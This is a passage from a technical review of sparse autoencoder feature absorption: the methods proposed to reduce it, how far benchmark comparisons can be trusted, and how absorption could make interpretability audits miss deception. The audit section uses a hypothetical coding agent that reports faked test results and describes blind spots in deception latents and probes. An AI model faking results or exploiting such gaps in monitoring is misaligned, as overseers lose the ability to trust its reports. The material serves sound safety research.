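Explained variance on general text changed by less than 1%. These results show that the original SAE was missing something in each domain and that a second SAE can recover part of it, but not that the new latents are clean detectors of rare concepts. Any hedging in the original SAE also remains. In the single-latent example, the original SAE's error when both features are present is 0.72 of the child's direction minus 0.17 of the parent's, so the second SAE would learn a slightly distorted version of the child feature.

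Both methods require someone to choose the domain in advance. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on a representative starting sample, which is a serious restriction when nobody has thought to look for the concept of interest.

Vafaii and colleagues avoid this by changing how the SAE learns. Their method, BeFOND, rescales each update using the expected frequencies of the latents and how often they occur together. The SAE then learns rare and common features at the same rate if the assumptions of their theorem hold, including that the expected frequencies match the observed ones. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with repeated steps that determine which latents should fire. In these steps, overlapping latents compete to explain the input.

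BeFOND was tested on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed, with one latent for each of the 16,384 features. It detected the rarest quarter of features better than any other method tested. After 1,000 updates, its F1 on those features was 0.28, higher than versions with ordinary gradient updates reached after 100,000. But even the rarest features in the benchmark occur about once in 2,000 inputs, far more often than a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

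On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND kept improving as Vafaii and colleagues widened it from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents. The accuracy of its best single latent, averaged over 113 classification tasks, rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each gained about 0.6 percentage points. At the largest width, BeFOND beat the Gemma Scope SAE, which scored 77.4%, despite training on 50 million tokens compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. BeFOND's repeated steps require more compute per token. The tasks do not specifically test rare concepts, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from features that other SAEs miss.

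## Tests of training methods meant to reduce absorption

Changing an SAE's width or L0 doesn't remove absorption. A narrower SAE has less absorption but more hedging, and a higher L0 produces main latents that fire on the wrong letters. Several groups have instead changed the SAE's training objective or structure. The best-tested of these designs is the Matryoshka SAE, which cuts first-letter absorption on Gemma-2-2B by a factor of roughly five to ten, with slightly worse reconstruction. Newer methods come close to its absorption score but mostly don't beat it.

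### How a Matryoshka SAE protects general latents

An ordinary SAE is scored only on its full reconstruction, so it makes no difference which latent supplies the "starts with S" direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and scored several reconstructions at once:

loss = ‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖²

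Here â₁ uses only a small first group of latents, â₂ uses that group plus the next one, and âₙ uses all of them. Another small term revives latents that never fire. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five nested sets, containing the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct every activation on their own, so training tends to fill them with features that are useful on many tokens, such as "starts with S" rather than "short". Suppose the S latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the last. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", four of the five reconstructions lose the S direction, because the "short" latent can supply it only in the fifth.

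The δ family from the proof for one parent and one child gives a sense of how strong this protection is. (The calculation is an extension of that proof and doesn't come from the paper.) Put the parent's latent in an inner level and the child's latent outside it, with an L1 penalty at both levels. On an input with both features, the inner reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁. It always lacks f₂, and absorption makes it lack δf₁ too, which adds an error of δ². Absorption also reduces the L1 penalty by λδ at each of the two levels. The part of the average loss that depends on δ is therefore

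p₁₁(δ² − 2λδ)

This is lowest at δ = λ. At λ = 0.05, the best SAE in the family moves 5% of the parent's direction into the child's latent, while an ordinary SAE moves all of it. The child's frequency p₁₁ multiplies both terms, so the best δ is the same for rare and common children.

Nesting does not protect against absorption if the parent and child latents are in the same group, because every nested reconstruction then includes both or neither. The child latent can then absorb the parent feature as easily as in an ordinary SAE.

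### Results for Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a tree of features. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered them with only small errors. They then used a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a general latent without these gaps. This is a single hand-picked case, but it is one of the few that don't involve spelling.

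The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of 65,536 latents trained on 500 million tokens. At an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Main latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also took about 50% longer to train. Feeding their reconstructions back into the language model hurt its predictions about as much as other designs' reconstructions did, at least at higher L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores among seven designs but did worse on reconstruction.

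The size of the improvement depends on how much influence the inner levels have. Bussmann and colleagues reduced that influence by weighting each level by the number of latents it adds. The reconstructions then hurt the model's predictions less, but absorption got worse. Using three levels instead of five had the same effect. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly further, but the reconstructions hurt predictions considerably more and the latents were harder to interpret. Five equally weighted levels is a reasonable compromise between an ordinary SAE and a strongly nested one, though no one has derived an optimum.

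### The cost in hedging

Matryoshka training scores each inner level as if it were a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that the method therefore replaces absorption with hedging. Latents in the inner levels mix in parts of correlated features whose own latents are in levels further out.

The two errors have opposite signs. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the encoder row of the parent's latent, and absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues tried to make the errors cancel by giving each level m its own weight βₘ:

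loss = Σ βₘ(‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ)

where Sₘ is the sparsity penalty on the latents in that level. If every weight is 1, this is a standard Matryoshka SAE. If every weight except the outermost is 0, it is an ordinary SAE.

The test used a parent feature that occurred on 25% of inputs and three child features that each accompanied it 15% of the time. The SAE had four latents and one inner level, which contained only the parent's latent. That latent was absorbed when the inner level had no weight, and it showed hedging when only the inner level's loss could shape it. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors roughly cancelled and the SAE was almost perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment tests whether training preserves that solution, not whether an SAE would find it.

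The cancellation was less complete when Chanin and colleagues gave the children different frequencies, letting them accompany the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time. The best single weight they found was 0.17, which left the parent's latent slightly hedged towards the most common child and slightly absorbed by the rarest. This may be because, in the calculation above for the δ family, the best amount of absorption doesn't depend on how common the child is, while hedging grows with the child's share of the parent's occurrences. Any one weight will therefore tend to over-correct for common children and under-correct for rare ones. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but they haven't tested this.

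Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, in which each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's weight. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives the innermost level a weight of about 0.32. They did ten training runs at each setting, which makes this one of the more careful comparisons in the area. SAEs with multipliers around 0.75 beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and the ordinary SAE on how well a single latent detects a given concept, and their absorption scores stayed good. They also did best on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether ablating the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier. Higher multipliers did better on Spurious Correlation Removal, which should measure much the same thing as TPP, and Chanin and colleagues couldn't explain the disagreement.

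### Penalties on overlapping latents

When the "short" latent absorbs the S direction, its decoder column tilts towards the S latent's. To discourage absorption, OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) therefore penalises cosine similarity between decoder columns.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a second ingredient. C²R stands for cross-sample consistency regularization, and it looks at how latents fire over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder column and adds

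ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents. Here ρ is the cosine between the two columns, or zero if that is negative, and ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared strengths over the batch.

The square root reverses the incentive that the L1 penalty creates. Take 100 tokens with the frequencies from the earlier worked example, so the parent occurs alone on 20 and with its child on 5, and keep every decoder column at length 1:

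| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | strength 1 on 25 tokens | strength 1 on 20 tokens |
| Child's latent | strength 1 on 5 tokens | strength √2 on 5 tokens |
| L1 penalty (sum of strengths) | 30 | 27.1 |
| ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ | 7.24 | 7.63 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the sum of norms. Adding five more firings to a latent that already fires often barely increases its norm, so the main latent can cover every case with little increase in the sum.

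Jin and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee against absorption, under a condition that held for 88% of the absorption pairs they checked. The guarantee is limited because, by their derivation, the sum of norms rises with absorption only above a certain level. In this example the level is one third, where the sum is 7.07, so penalising the norms alone would favour partial absorption over none. In a typical pair from their SAEs, where the parent's signal is much stronger overall than the child's, the level is about 10%. Below that level, only the factor ρ² can make the penalty rise with absorption. If the parent's and child's true directions are at right angles, ρ is zero without absorption, and so is the penalty.

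Real features can have overlapping directions, and this kind of penalty then pushes correct columns apart too. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features that are moderately aligned.

It's also unclear how strongly either penalty acts on first-letter absorption. The real "short" latent has a cosine of only about 0.12 with the S direction, which would make ρ² about 0.014, and its nearest neighbour may well be another latent. The measured improvement is still substantial.

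Jin and colleagues compared four SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100, and trained each design five times. The KL score measures how closely the language model's output matches its original output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. A perfect SAE would score 1.

| | Absorption score (95% interval) | KL score | Latents that never fire |
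|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

Jin and colleagues say that C²R has the best absorption score in these runs, but Matryoshka's is clearly lower. Elsewhere they set Matryoshka aside because it reduces reconstruction quality. That loss is small here, at 0.0024 on the KL score. On this evidence, Matryoshka is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid gaps in general latents.

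C²R adds only slightly more training time than OrtSAE, which adds less than 10%. Adding C²R to a TopK SAE lowered the absorption score from 0.268 to 0.075, and adding it to OrtSAE lowered the score from 0.061 to 0.052. Decoder columns trained with C²R also overlap less than those of a Matryoshka SAE, with an average largest cosine similarity of 0.10 compared with 0.19.

The results also vary by language model. On Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.098 for OrtSAE, 0.041 for C²R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. On Qwen3-8B, C²R had the lowest score, 0.002, but even the BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.007, which leaves little to improve.

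One ablation shows that selecting an SAE on its absorption score alone can lead to choosing a damaged one. Jin and colleagues removed the nearest-neighbour rule, so that the penalty applied to all pairs of latents. The absorption score fell to 0.026, less than half of C²R's score in the same comparison, but the overlap between columns rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and the KL score fell to 0.944.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

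*Tree SAE* takes a more direct route and assigns each child latent a parent latent. The child can fire only if its parent fires:

zᶜ = (the child's ordinary strength) if zᵖ > 0, and 0 otherwise

If a child latent in the tree can be active only when its assigned parent is active, the child can't replace that parent. A nested loss like Matryoshka's also trains the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones.

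The rule's definition leaves two gaps. A child can still fire when its parent fires very weakly, so partial absorption remains possible. The rule also covers only assigned pairs, so if the "short" latent sits under some parent other than "starts with S", or under none, it can absorb the S direction. Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so training has to find it. Every few thousand steps, the method moves child latents that never fire to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly.

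The experiments used layer 5 of GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption scores, both much better than a TopK SAE's, though the paper shows the scores only in plots. Tree SAEs reconstructed the activations better than either of the others, which would make them attractive if the absorption result holds up. They also had more latents that never fire, which the paper attributes to the rigid structure. GPT-2 small has well under a tenth of the 2 billion parameters that SAEBench's first-letter test requires, so these absorption scores deserve much less weight than the Gemma results.

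The comparison in *Tree SAE* also included matching pursuit SAEs, a design from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). They had recovered hierarchies well on artificial data, but on GPT-2 their absorption was considerably worse than the plain TopK SAE's, even though they had the best reconstruction of all the designs tested. Success on a small artificial hierarchy is evidently not enough to predict success on a language model.

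Two other proposals address somewhat different problems. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents in every run or at every sparsity level. It distils a Matryoshka SAE into a core of latents meant to be more stable and less redundant. This would make it easier to keep using the same label across SAEs, but a stable latent can still fail to fire on some examples of its concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, which tested families of related concepts in GPT-2, uses groups of latents in place of single ones. In principle, a group containing both the general latent and the specific ones would register a concept even when only one of them fires, though a latent outside the group could still absorb it.

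### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Most papers in this area train one SAE per setting and compare SAEBench scores. Chanin's audit, which showed a perfect SAE scoring below trained ones, also tested whether the benchmark's metrics can distinguish similar SAEs. It compared four Matryoshka variants that differed only in their number of levels, with three training runs of each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between variants that clearly exceeded the chance variation between runs and checkpoints, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs.

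The metrics also ranked SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 across SAEs of very different designs. Across the similar Matryoshka variants it was 0.08, so researchers could often find a metric on which their variant wins.

Chanin recommends dropping TPP and Spurious Correlation Removal. At some settings, an SAE's scores on both metrics got worse the longer it trained. This weakens part of the case for the methods above, because the Matryoshka, *Feature Hedging* and C²R papers all cite one or both metrics as evidence that their latents separate concepts better. It may also explain why the two metrics disagreed about the best multiplier. The results on detecting concepts with a single latent are somewhat more reliable, particularly with ten runs per setting.

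Jin and colleagues' repeated runs give an idea of how noisy the absorption score is, which the audit didn't cover. If their intervals are standard t-intervals, the scores of individual OrtSAE and C²R runs have a standard deviation of about 0.016. By the rule Chanin applies to other metrics, two single runs would need to differ by about 0.06 for the difference to be reliable.

By that standard, the gap between BatchTopK and any of the three remedies is well established. The gap between Matryoshka and C²R is too, since five runs of each are enough to separate 0.036 from 0.066. The difference between OrtSAE and C²R isn't significant in these runs. But C²R scored lower than OrtSAE in all six settings that Jin and colleagues tried, including other models, layers and training texts, so I suspect it has a small real advantage.

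Absorption scores are much harder to compare across papers than within one. A BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.49 in one paper, at an L0 of 40, and 0.19 in another, at an L0 of 100. The difference in L0 probably accounts for much of the gap, though the training text differed too. A method could therefore seem to reduce absorption only because it raised L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing each new method with its baseline at several L0 values between 20 and 200, partly to avoid this problem and partly because a gap that persists across L0 values is unlikely to be noise.

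### Whether the gains extend beyond first letters

All the absorption scores in this comparison are based on first-letter features, so a method could score well without reducing absorption in other feature hierarchies.

Matryoshka SAEs may not protect rare concepts from absorption. The nested loss protects a parent only if its latent is in an earlier group than the child's. A letter feature is useful on a large share of tokens, so its latent should easily end up in an early group, but the latent for a rare general concept with even rarer special cases probably wouldn't. In the SAE that scored 0.05, the last group contains 34,816 latents, more than half the total. If the parent and child are both in that group, the loss treats them exactly as an ordinary SAE's loss would, and the first-letter score can't detect any resulting absorption.

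Bussmann and colleagues tried a version that might help, in which the boundaries between levels change at random during training, so that a boundary can fall between any two latents. On Gemma-2-2B, random boundaries did about as well as fixed ones on most metrics and slightly worse on a few, so the researchers kept the fixed ones. None of those metrics tests rare parents, where random boundaries would be most likely to help.

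*Tree SAE* provides the most direct evidence on other hierarchies. It looks for pairs of latents in which one (the parent) fires on nearly every token where the other (the child) does, then checks whether the two are related in meaning. A pair passes if both latents' decoder columns are among the five that best match a probe trained for the child's concept. Matryoshka SAEs had far fewer passing pairs than Tree SAEs, even though their absorption scores were similar.

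Many of the failures are easy to understand on inspection. One latent fired on a fifth of all tokens with no clear meaning, so it appeared to be the parent of almost every other latent. Another, from a Tree SAE, fired mainly on words about time, like "weekdays" and "morning", but one of its apparent children fired on "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent was only weakly active. Building a hierarchy into an SAE therefore doesn't guarantee that the hierarchy will be sensible.

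This test is biased towards the design that scores best on it, because *Tree SAE* proposed both, and the design's loss encourages the alignment that the test measures. The test also doesn't measure absorption, since a Matryoshka SAE could have general latents that have no gaps but still don't align with their children in this way. But the test does show that a good first-letter score is weak evidence of how an SAE organises other concepts.

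Bussmann and colleagues also trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, where the correct features are known. They measured how well the latents captured facts about the board. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other designs at low L0 and somewhat worse at high L0, without the large advantage they had shown on first letters. The researchers attribute the weaker results at high L0 to the chess model's activations having only 512 dimensions.

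A better test would repeat the absorption measurement on parent features of different frequencies and record which group each parent's main latent falls in. If the explanation above is right, Matryoshka SAEs should show little absorption for parents in the inner groups and roughly ordinary rates for families entirely within the last group.

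## How absorption could make a safety audit miss or misreport rare behaviour

Absorption matters for safety because an auditor may treat a silent latent as evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a model deceives its users. A natural procedure has four steps:

1. Find a latent that seems to track deception.
2. Label it by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.
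3. Check the label on some known examples of deception.
4. Run the model on many new tasks and, if the latent stays silent, conclude that the model did not deceive anyone.

Absorption can make the conclusion in the fourth step wrong even when the first three steps go well. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about deception and bias, where an auditor needs a latent that tracks every case. Their concern is an extrapolation from results on first letters, since there seem to be no published absorption rates for deception.

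### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an auditor has 200 transcripts in which a model deceives a user. In 190 of them, the deception is ordinary, such as a lie about a fact. In the other 10, the model is working as a coding agent and reports invented test results. The SAE has a "deception" latent and a narrower latent for invented test results, and the narrower latent has absorbed the deception direction.

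| | Transcripts | "Deception" latent fires on | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deception | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Faked test results | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 200 | 190 | 95% |

A recall of 95% would look good for most detectors, and the ten misses look like noise unless someone sorts them by kind. If the auditor checks only a random 50 of the 200 transcripts, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them contains a faked test, in which case the measured recall will be perfect.

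The 95% also depends on the mix of cases. If the developer trains the model until the ordinary lies stop but the faked tests continue, the latent's recall on the remaining deception is zero, even if the SAE has not changed. The latent stays inactive whether test results are real or faked, so its inactivity is not evidence that they are real. When the latent fires, it is still good evidence of deception, because absorption can leave precision unchanged. An auditor can therefore use the latent to find possible deception, but not to rule it out.

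The example may overstate the problem, because absorption happens token by token and the auditor misses a transcript only if the latent fires on none of its tokens. If the agent fakes a result and later lies about having run the tests, the "deception" latent could still fire on the lie. But long transcripts also give a latent more chances to fire wrongly, so an auditor may count only strong firings. Partial absorption, which weakens a latent's firing without stopping it, then causes misses too.

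### Missed, misreported and scattered cases

The auditor's conclusion about the ten transcripts depends on which other latents they look at. If they monitor only the "deception" latent, they miss all ten.

An auditor who reads every latent that fires strongly will find the absorbing latent. If that latent is labelled "software tests", the auditor will report that the model was processing software tests, which is true but leaves out the deception.

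This outcome requires a bad label as well as absorption. A latent that fired on all software tests could hardly absorb deception, because it would add the deception direction to every honest test report. If one software-test passage in 100 involves faking and λ is 0.05, then by the earlier formula for imperfect hierarchies the latent would absorb only about 0.025% of the deception direction. The absorbing latent must therefore be specific to faked results, which makes the label "software tests" too broad.

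*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two such labels. Neuronpedia, a website of SAE latents and their labels, describes one latent as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the latent, because it responds to the Dart programming language. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Absorption would do much less damage here than in spelling if the latent were labelled accurately. Anyone who saw the label "invented test results" would recognise deception, whereas a reader couldn't tell from the label "short" that the latent also carries "starts with S". The danger is greatest when an auditor can't infer the parent concept from the child's name, or when an automatic labeller describes the topic of the passages rather than what the model is doing in them.

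The ten cases could also be spread across several latents. Suppose four of them activate a latent for "all tests passed" messages, three activate one for hard-coded return values, and three activate one for skipped tests. None of these labels is alarming, and each latent accounts for at most 2% of the deceptive transcripts. The auditor would have to notice that three apparently unrelated latents share a component.

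A LessWrong post, *looking for feature absorption automatically*, gives an example of absorption in which neither concept is a special case of the other. An SAE could represent "deception" and "Monday" with three latents: deception except on Mondays, Monday except in deceptive contexts, and deception on Mondays. The post proves that, if the features are orthogonal, these latents can reconstruct every combination perfectly without any two firing together. This requires an additional latent, so it should be less common than absorption in a strict hierarchy.

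Automated audits can add to these problems when they filter latents. In *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing methods on models with planted hidden behaviours, one tool gives an AI auditor the SAE latents that fire on 50 fixed prompts. The tool keeps the 50 strongest latents at each token, and a language model then discards any that it considers low-level or syntactic. It also drops tokens whose latents do not form a coherent group. Partial absorption could weaken a "deception" latent enough to push it out of the top 50, and the language model could discard an absorbing latent because of a label such as "test output format".

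### Why standard reliability tests can miss the gap

Testing each latent's reliability might expose the gap. Tian and colleagues generated realistic passages for such tests. Human raters who did not know each passage's source judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

However, the new passages resemble those on which the latent already fires. If the "deception" latent's examples contain no faked tests, the generated passages probably won't either, and the latent could score 100% while missing every faked test. The method also excludes latents that have too few examples or don't fire reliably on shortened versions of their examples. In Gemma Scope SAEs, these exclusions removed 51% of latents at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million.

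Testing with paraphrases also starts from passages on which the latent fires, so it can miss the same cases, where absorption keeps the latent from firing. It does reveal another reason a latent may fail to fire. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often active latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active when the text was reworded. For rare latents, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, the average fell from 64.5% to 49.7% as K, the number of latents allowed to be active at once, rose from 32 to 128. Common latents were far more stable.

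Huang and colleagues trace these losses to the cut-off that decides which latents fire. Latents close to the cut-off dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. This is a separate problem from absorption. A larger K reduces the pressure to absorb, but here it made rare latents less reliable.

When a latent fails to activate, an auditor shouldn't assume that absorption is the cause. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that most latents with labels about deception did not activate while models were plainly lying, but the cause is unknown. Rewording the text can help to distinguish absorption from an activation just below the cut-off. Some paraphrases should activate a latent that was just below the cut-off. But if a latent for faked tests has absorbed the deception direction, the "deception" latent should stay inactive for as long as the faked tests remain in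 the text.

### What happens when an auditor intervenes on the main latent

Auditors also change latents to test what they do. Suppose that deceptive transcripts contain one unit of the deception direction, that the absorbing latent supplies all of it in the faked-test cases, and that the main latent's decoder column has length 1. The table shows how much of the direction is left after each intervention:

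| Intervention | Honest | Ordinary deception | Faked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set the "deception" latent to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set the "deception" latent to 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Subtract one unit of its decoder column everywhere | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the "deception" latent has no effect on the faked tests, because the latent is already at zero. The auditor might conclude that the model fakes tests without using its deception feature, even though the feature is present and still affects the output.

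The effect of steering (changing a latent or direction to alter the model's behaviour) depends on the method. Setting the latent to a fixed value overshoots in the faked-test cases, because it adds to what the absorbing latent already supplies. Subtracting the main latent's decoder column works on both kinds of deception, because the column still points in the right direction after absorption. But it also pushes honest transcripts below zero, which may have side effects.

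The letter-editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues used the kind of intervention that absorption should block, and it changed some tokens completely and others not at all. Editing worked better with SAEs of about 16,000 latents than with SAEs of about 65,000, as expected if wider SAEs absorb more. But the narrower SAEs' latents were also better classifiers in general, so absorption may not be the only reason.

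Circuit analysis tries to find the small set of latents and connections that produces a behaviour. If auditors start from the "deception" latent, they will miss the circuit for faked tests. Starting from all 200 transcripts may not help. Suppose each latent's score is its average effect across the transcripts, and removing the deception direction has an effect of 1 in any deceptive transcript. The main latent then scores 0.95 and the absorbing latent 0.05, so a cut-off of 0.1 would remove the absorbing latent from the circuit. If the cases are scattered across the three narrow latents, those score only 0.02, 0.015 and 0.015. Analysing the ten transcripts separately from the rest would avoid this, but the auditors would first have to know that they form a group.

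### Which behaviours are common enough to be absorbed

A child feature can absorb its parent only if the child has its own latent. The behaviours that worry auditors most may be too rare for the autoencoder to learn one, in which case they would not cause absorption.

A rough calculation shows which behaviours are at risk. If the earlier estimate of about a billion latents for a once-in-a-billion concept scales down, an SAE with N working latents covers concepts that appear more often than about once in N tokens. Suppose deception of all kinds appears on one token in 1,000, and the auditor checks 50 random examples of it:

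| Working latents | Smallest share of deception that earns its own latent | Expected examples among the auditor's 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | about 6% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

In the small SAE, any kind of deception common enough to be absorbed would probably show up in the auditor's sample. In the large SAE, a kind that makes up between 0.1% and 1% of deception could have its own latent and still, more likely than not, be missing from the 50 examples. By this reasoning, absorption is a greater danger to audits that use very wide SAEs. Wide SAEs also show higher absorption rates on first letters, which would add to the danger.

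Absorption depends on how often a behaviour appears in the SAE's training text. An SAE trained on web pages may have had almost no examples of coding agents inventing test results, even if the audited model does this every day. The SAE would then probably have no latent for the behaviour, and so couldn't absorb deception into it.

There is little direct evidence on how absorption varies with frequency. Jin and colleagues compared the 26 first-letter features and found slightly more absorption for common letters than for rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 10%. But this comparison covers parent features, not children, and appears to come from an SAE trained with their remedy. Even X is presumably far more common in text than the behaviours auditors look for.

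If faked tests have no latent of their own, the "deception" latent should fire on them, perhaps a little more strongly than usual because of hedging. This is better than absorption for an auditor who only needs to detect deception. But the auditor can't tell from this latent what kind of deception occurred, and won't get this signal if deception as a whole has no latent.

A deception latent also won't fire if the model doesn't represent the behaviour as deception. A model might invent test output because such output usually comes next in a log, without representing it as false. The latent would then be correctly inactive, and the auditor would be wrong to assume that the model represents faked tests as a kind of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a related ambiguity in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A prompt meant to make a model lie can sometimes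 seem to change what the model believes instead, so its false statement may be sincere.

Looking for absorbing latents does not help when a behaviour has no latent. It is more useful to test the model's behaviour directly, train a probe on its activations, or train an SAE on text about the relevant subject, as Muhamed and colleagues did. The last two still require the auditor to have some idea of what to look for.

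### Checks that use labelled cases

Measuring **recall by subtype** is the simplest way to check for missed cases. In the table for the 200 transcripts, a separate row for faked tests reveals the problem. A taxonomy of deception can suggest which rows to include. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a taxonomy of 16 types, including evasion, forgery and partial truth. They find that probes matched to the type of deception can do considerably better than a single general probe.

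Results for a rare subtype will be imprecise. At 95% confidence, a latent that misses all ten examples could still have a true recall of up to 26%, and one that fires on all ten could have a recall as low as 74%. An auditor can also leave out the subtype that matters because nobody thought of it.

A probe can show whether the information is present when the latent does not fire. If the auditor trains the probe only on honest transcripts and ordinary deception, and it still detects the faked tests, the two kinds of deception probably share a direction that the latent fails to track. Adding the faked tests to the training set may make the probe a better detector, but its success would no longer show that the direction is shared, because it could have learned a separate cue for faked tests.

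A probe may also track something other than what its name suggests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes for truth, lies or deception and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they separate the intended concept from correlated ones. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its honest answers. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive contexts when labelled examples exist.

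**Projection onto the probe** helps with misreported cases by identifying which latents carry the direction. The auditor calculates each firing latent's share of the probe direction, as in the SAEBench score, by dividing the amount the latent contributes by the amount in the activation. On a faked-test transcript, the "deception" latent would have a share of 0 and the "software tests" latent perhaps 0.9. The auditor would then know to reread the second latent's examples and correct its label. When several latents carry the direction, Chanin and colleagues suggest adding up the largest shares, but say it is hard to find a principled way to choose how many to include. Any error in the probe carries over into the shares, and only an ablation can show that the model uses the direction.

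An auditor can recover scattered cases by training a classifier on several latents together, so that a transcript counts as deceptive if it activates the main latent or one of the narrow ones. But choosing the group by overall accuracy may leave out the latents that are needed. In the example, with perfect precision, adding the absorbing latent raises F1 from 0.974 to 1. That gain of 0.026 is below the 0.03 that Chanin and colleagues require before they count another main latent. If the cases are scattered, the best single addition raises F1 by only 0.01. Giving each subtype equal weight would solve this if the auditor has subtype labels.

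A large SAE also has so many latents that some will match ten transcripts by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* demonstrates this effect with an untrained SAE for images, whose best matches to human concepts improved steadily as its width grew from 128 to 4,096. An auditor should therefore test the chosen group of latents on new cases. A probe may also be simpler, since *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear overall gain from SAE latents over ordinary activations in detecting deception.

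When real examples are scarce, an auditor can plant some. The auditor can write transcripts that contain faked tests, or train a copy of the model to fake them, and see whether the latent fires. The check is more informative when the latent fails to fire, because a success covers only the kind of case the auditor planted. The trained copy may also behave for different reasons than a model that learned to deceive on its own. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, which may be a learned reflex with no intention to mislead. They argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence, which limits probes and recall figures as much as planted tests.

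### Checks for unknown behaviours

Auditors looking for unknown behaviours have no labelled cases, so they can't train a probe for them or measure recall. They could instead search for latents whose decoder columns partly align with the "deception" latent's column but whose encoder rows do not.

Absorbing latents don't always show this mismatch. In the LessWrong post's version of absorption, the absorbing latent's encoder row and decoder column are identical, and a negative offset stops it from firing when only the parent feature is present. Only the main latent's row and column differ. The search also needs a parent to start from, so it can find hidden cases of deception but not a kind of misbehaviour the auditor has no latent for.

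The post tested a more general search on Gemma-2-2B, but it did not work in practice. The search looked for pairs of latents that never fire together but have similar effects on the latents of a later SAE, as a main latent and an absorbing latent should. Some of the pairs it found seemed unrelated, and others did fire together on a suitable prompt, even though the search had used about a million prompts to rule this out. It could also pick out pairs of single-word latents, such as "Barack" and "Obama", which never fire on the same token but have similar effects. Likely cases of absorption appeared at both high and low similarity, so no cut-off could separate them from the rest.

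## Evidence from detection tests and from audits of real models

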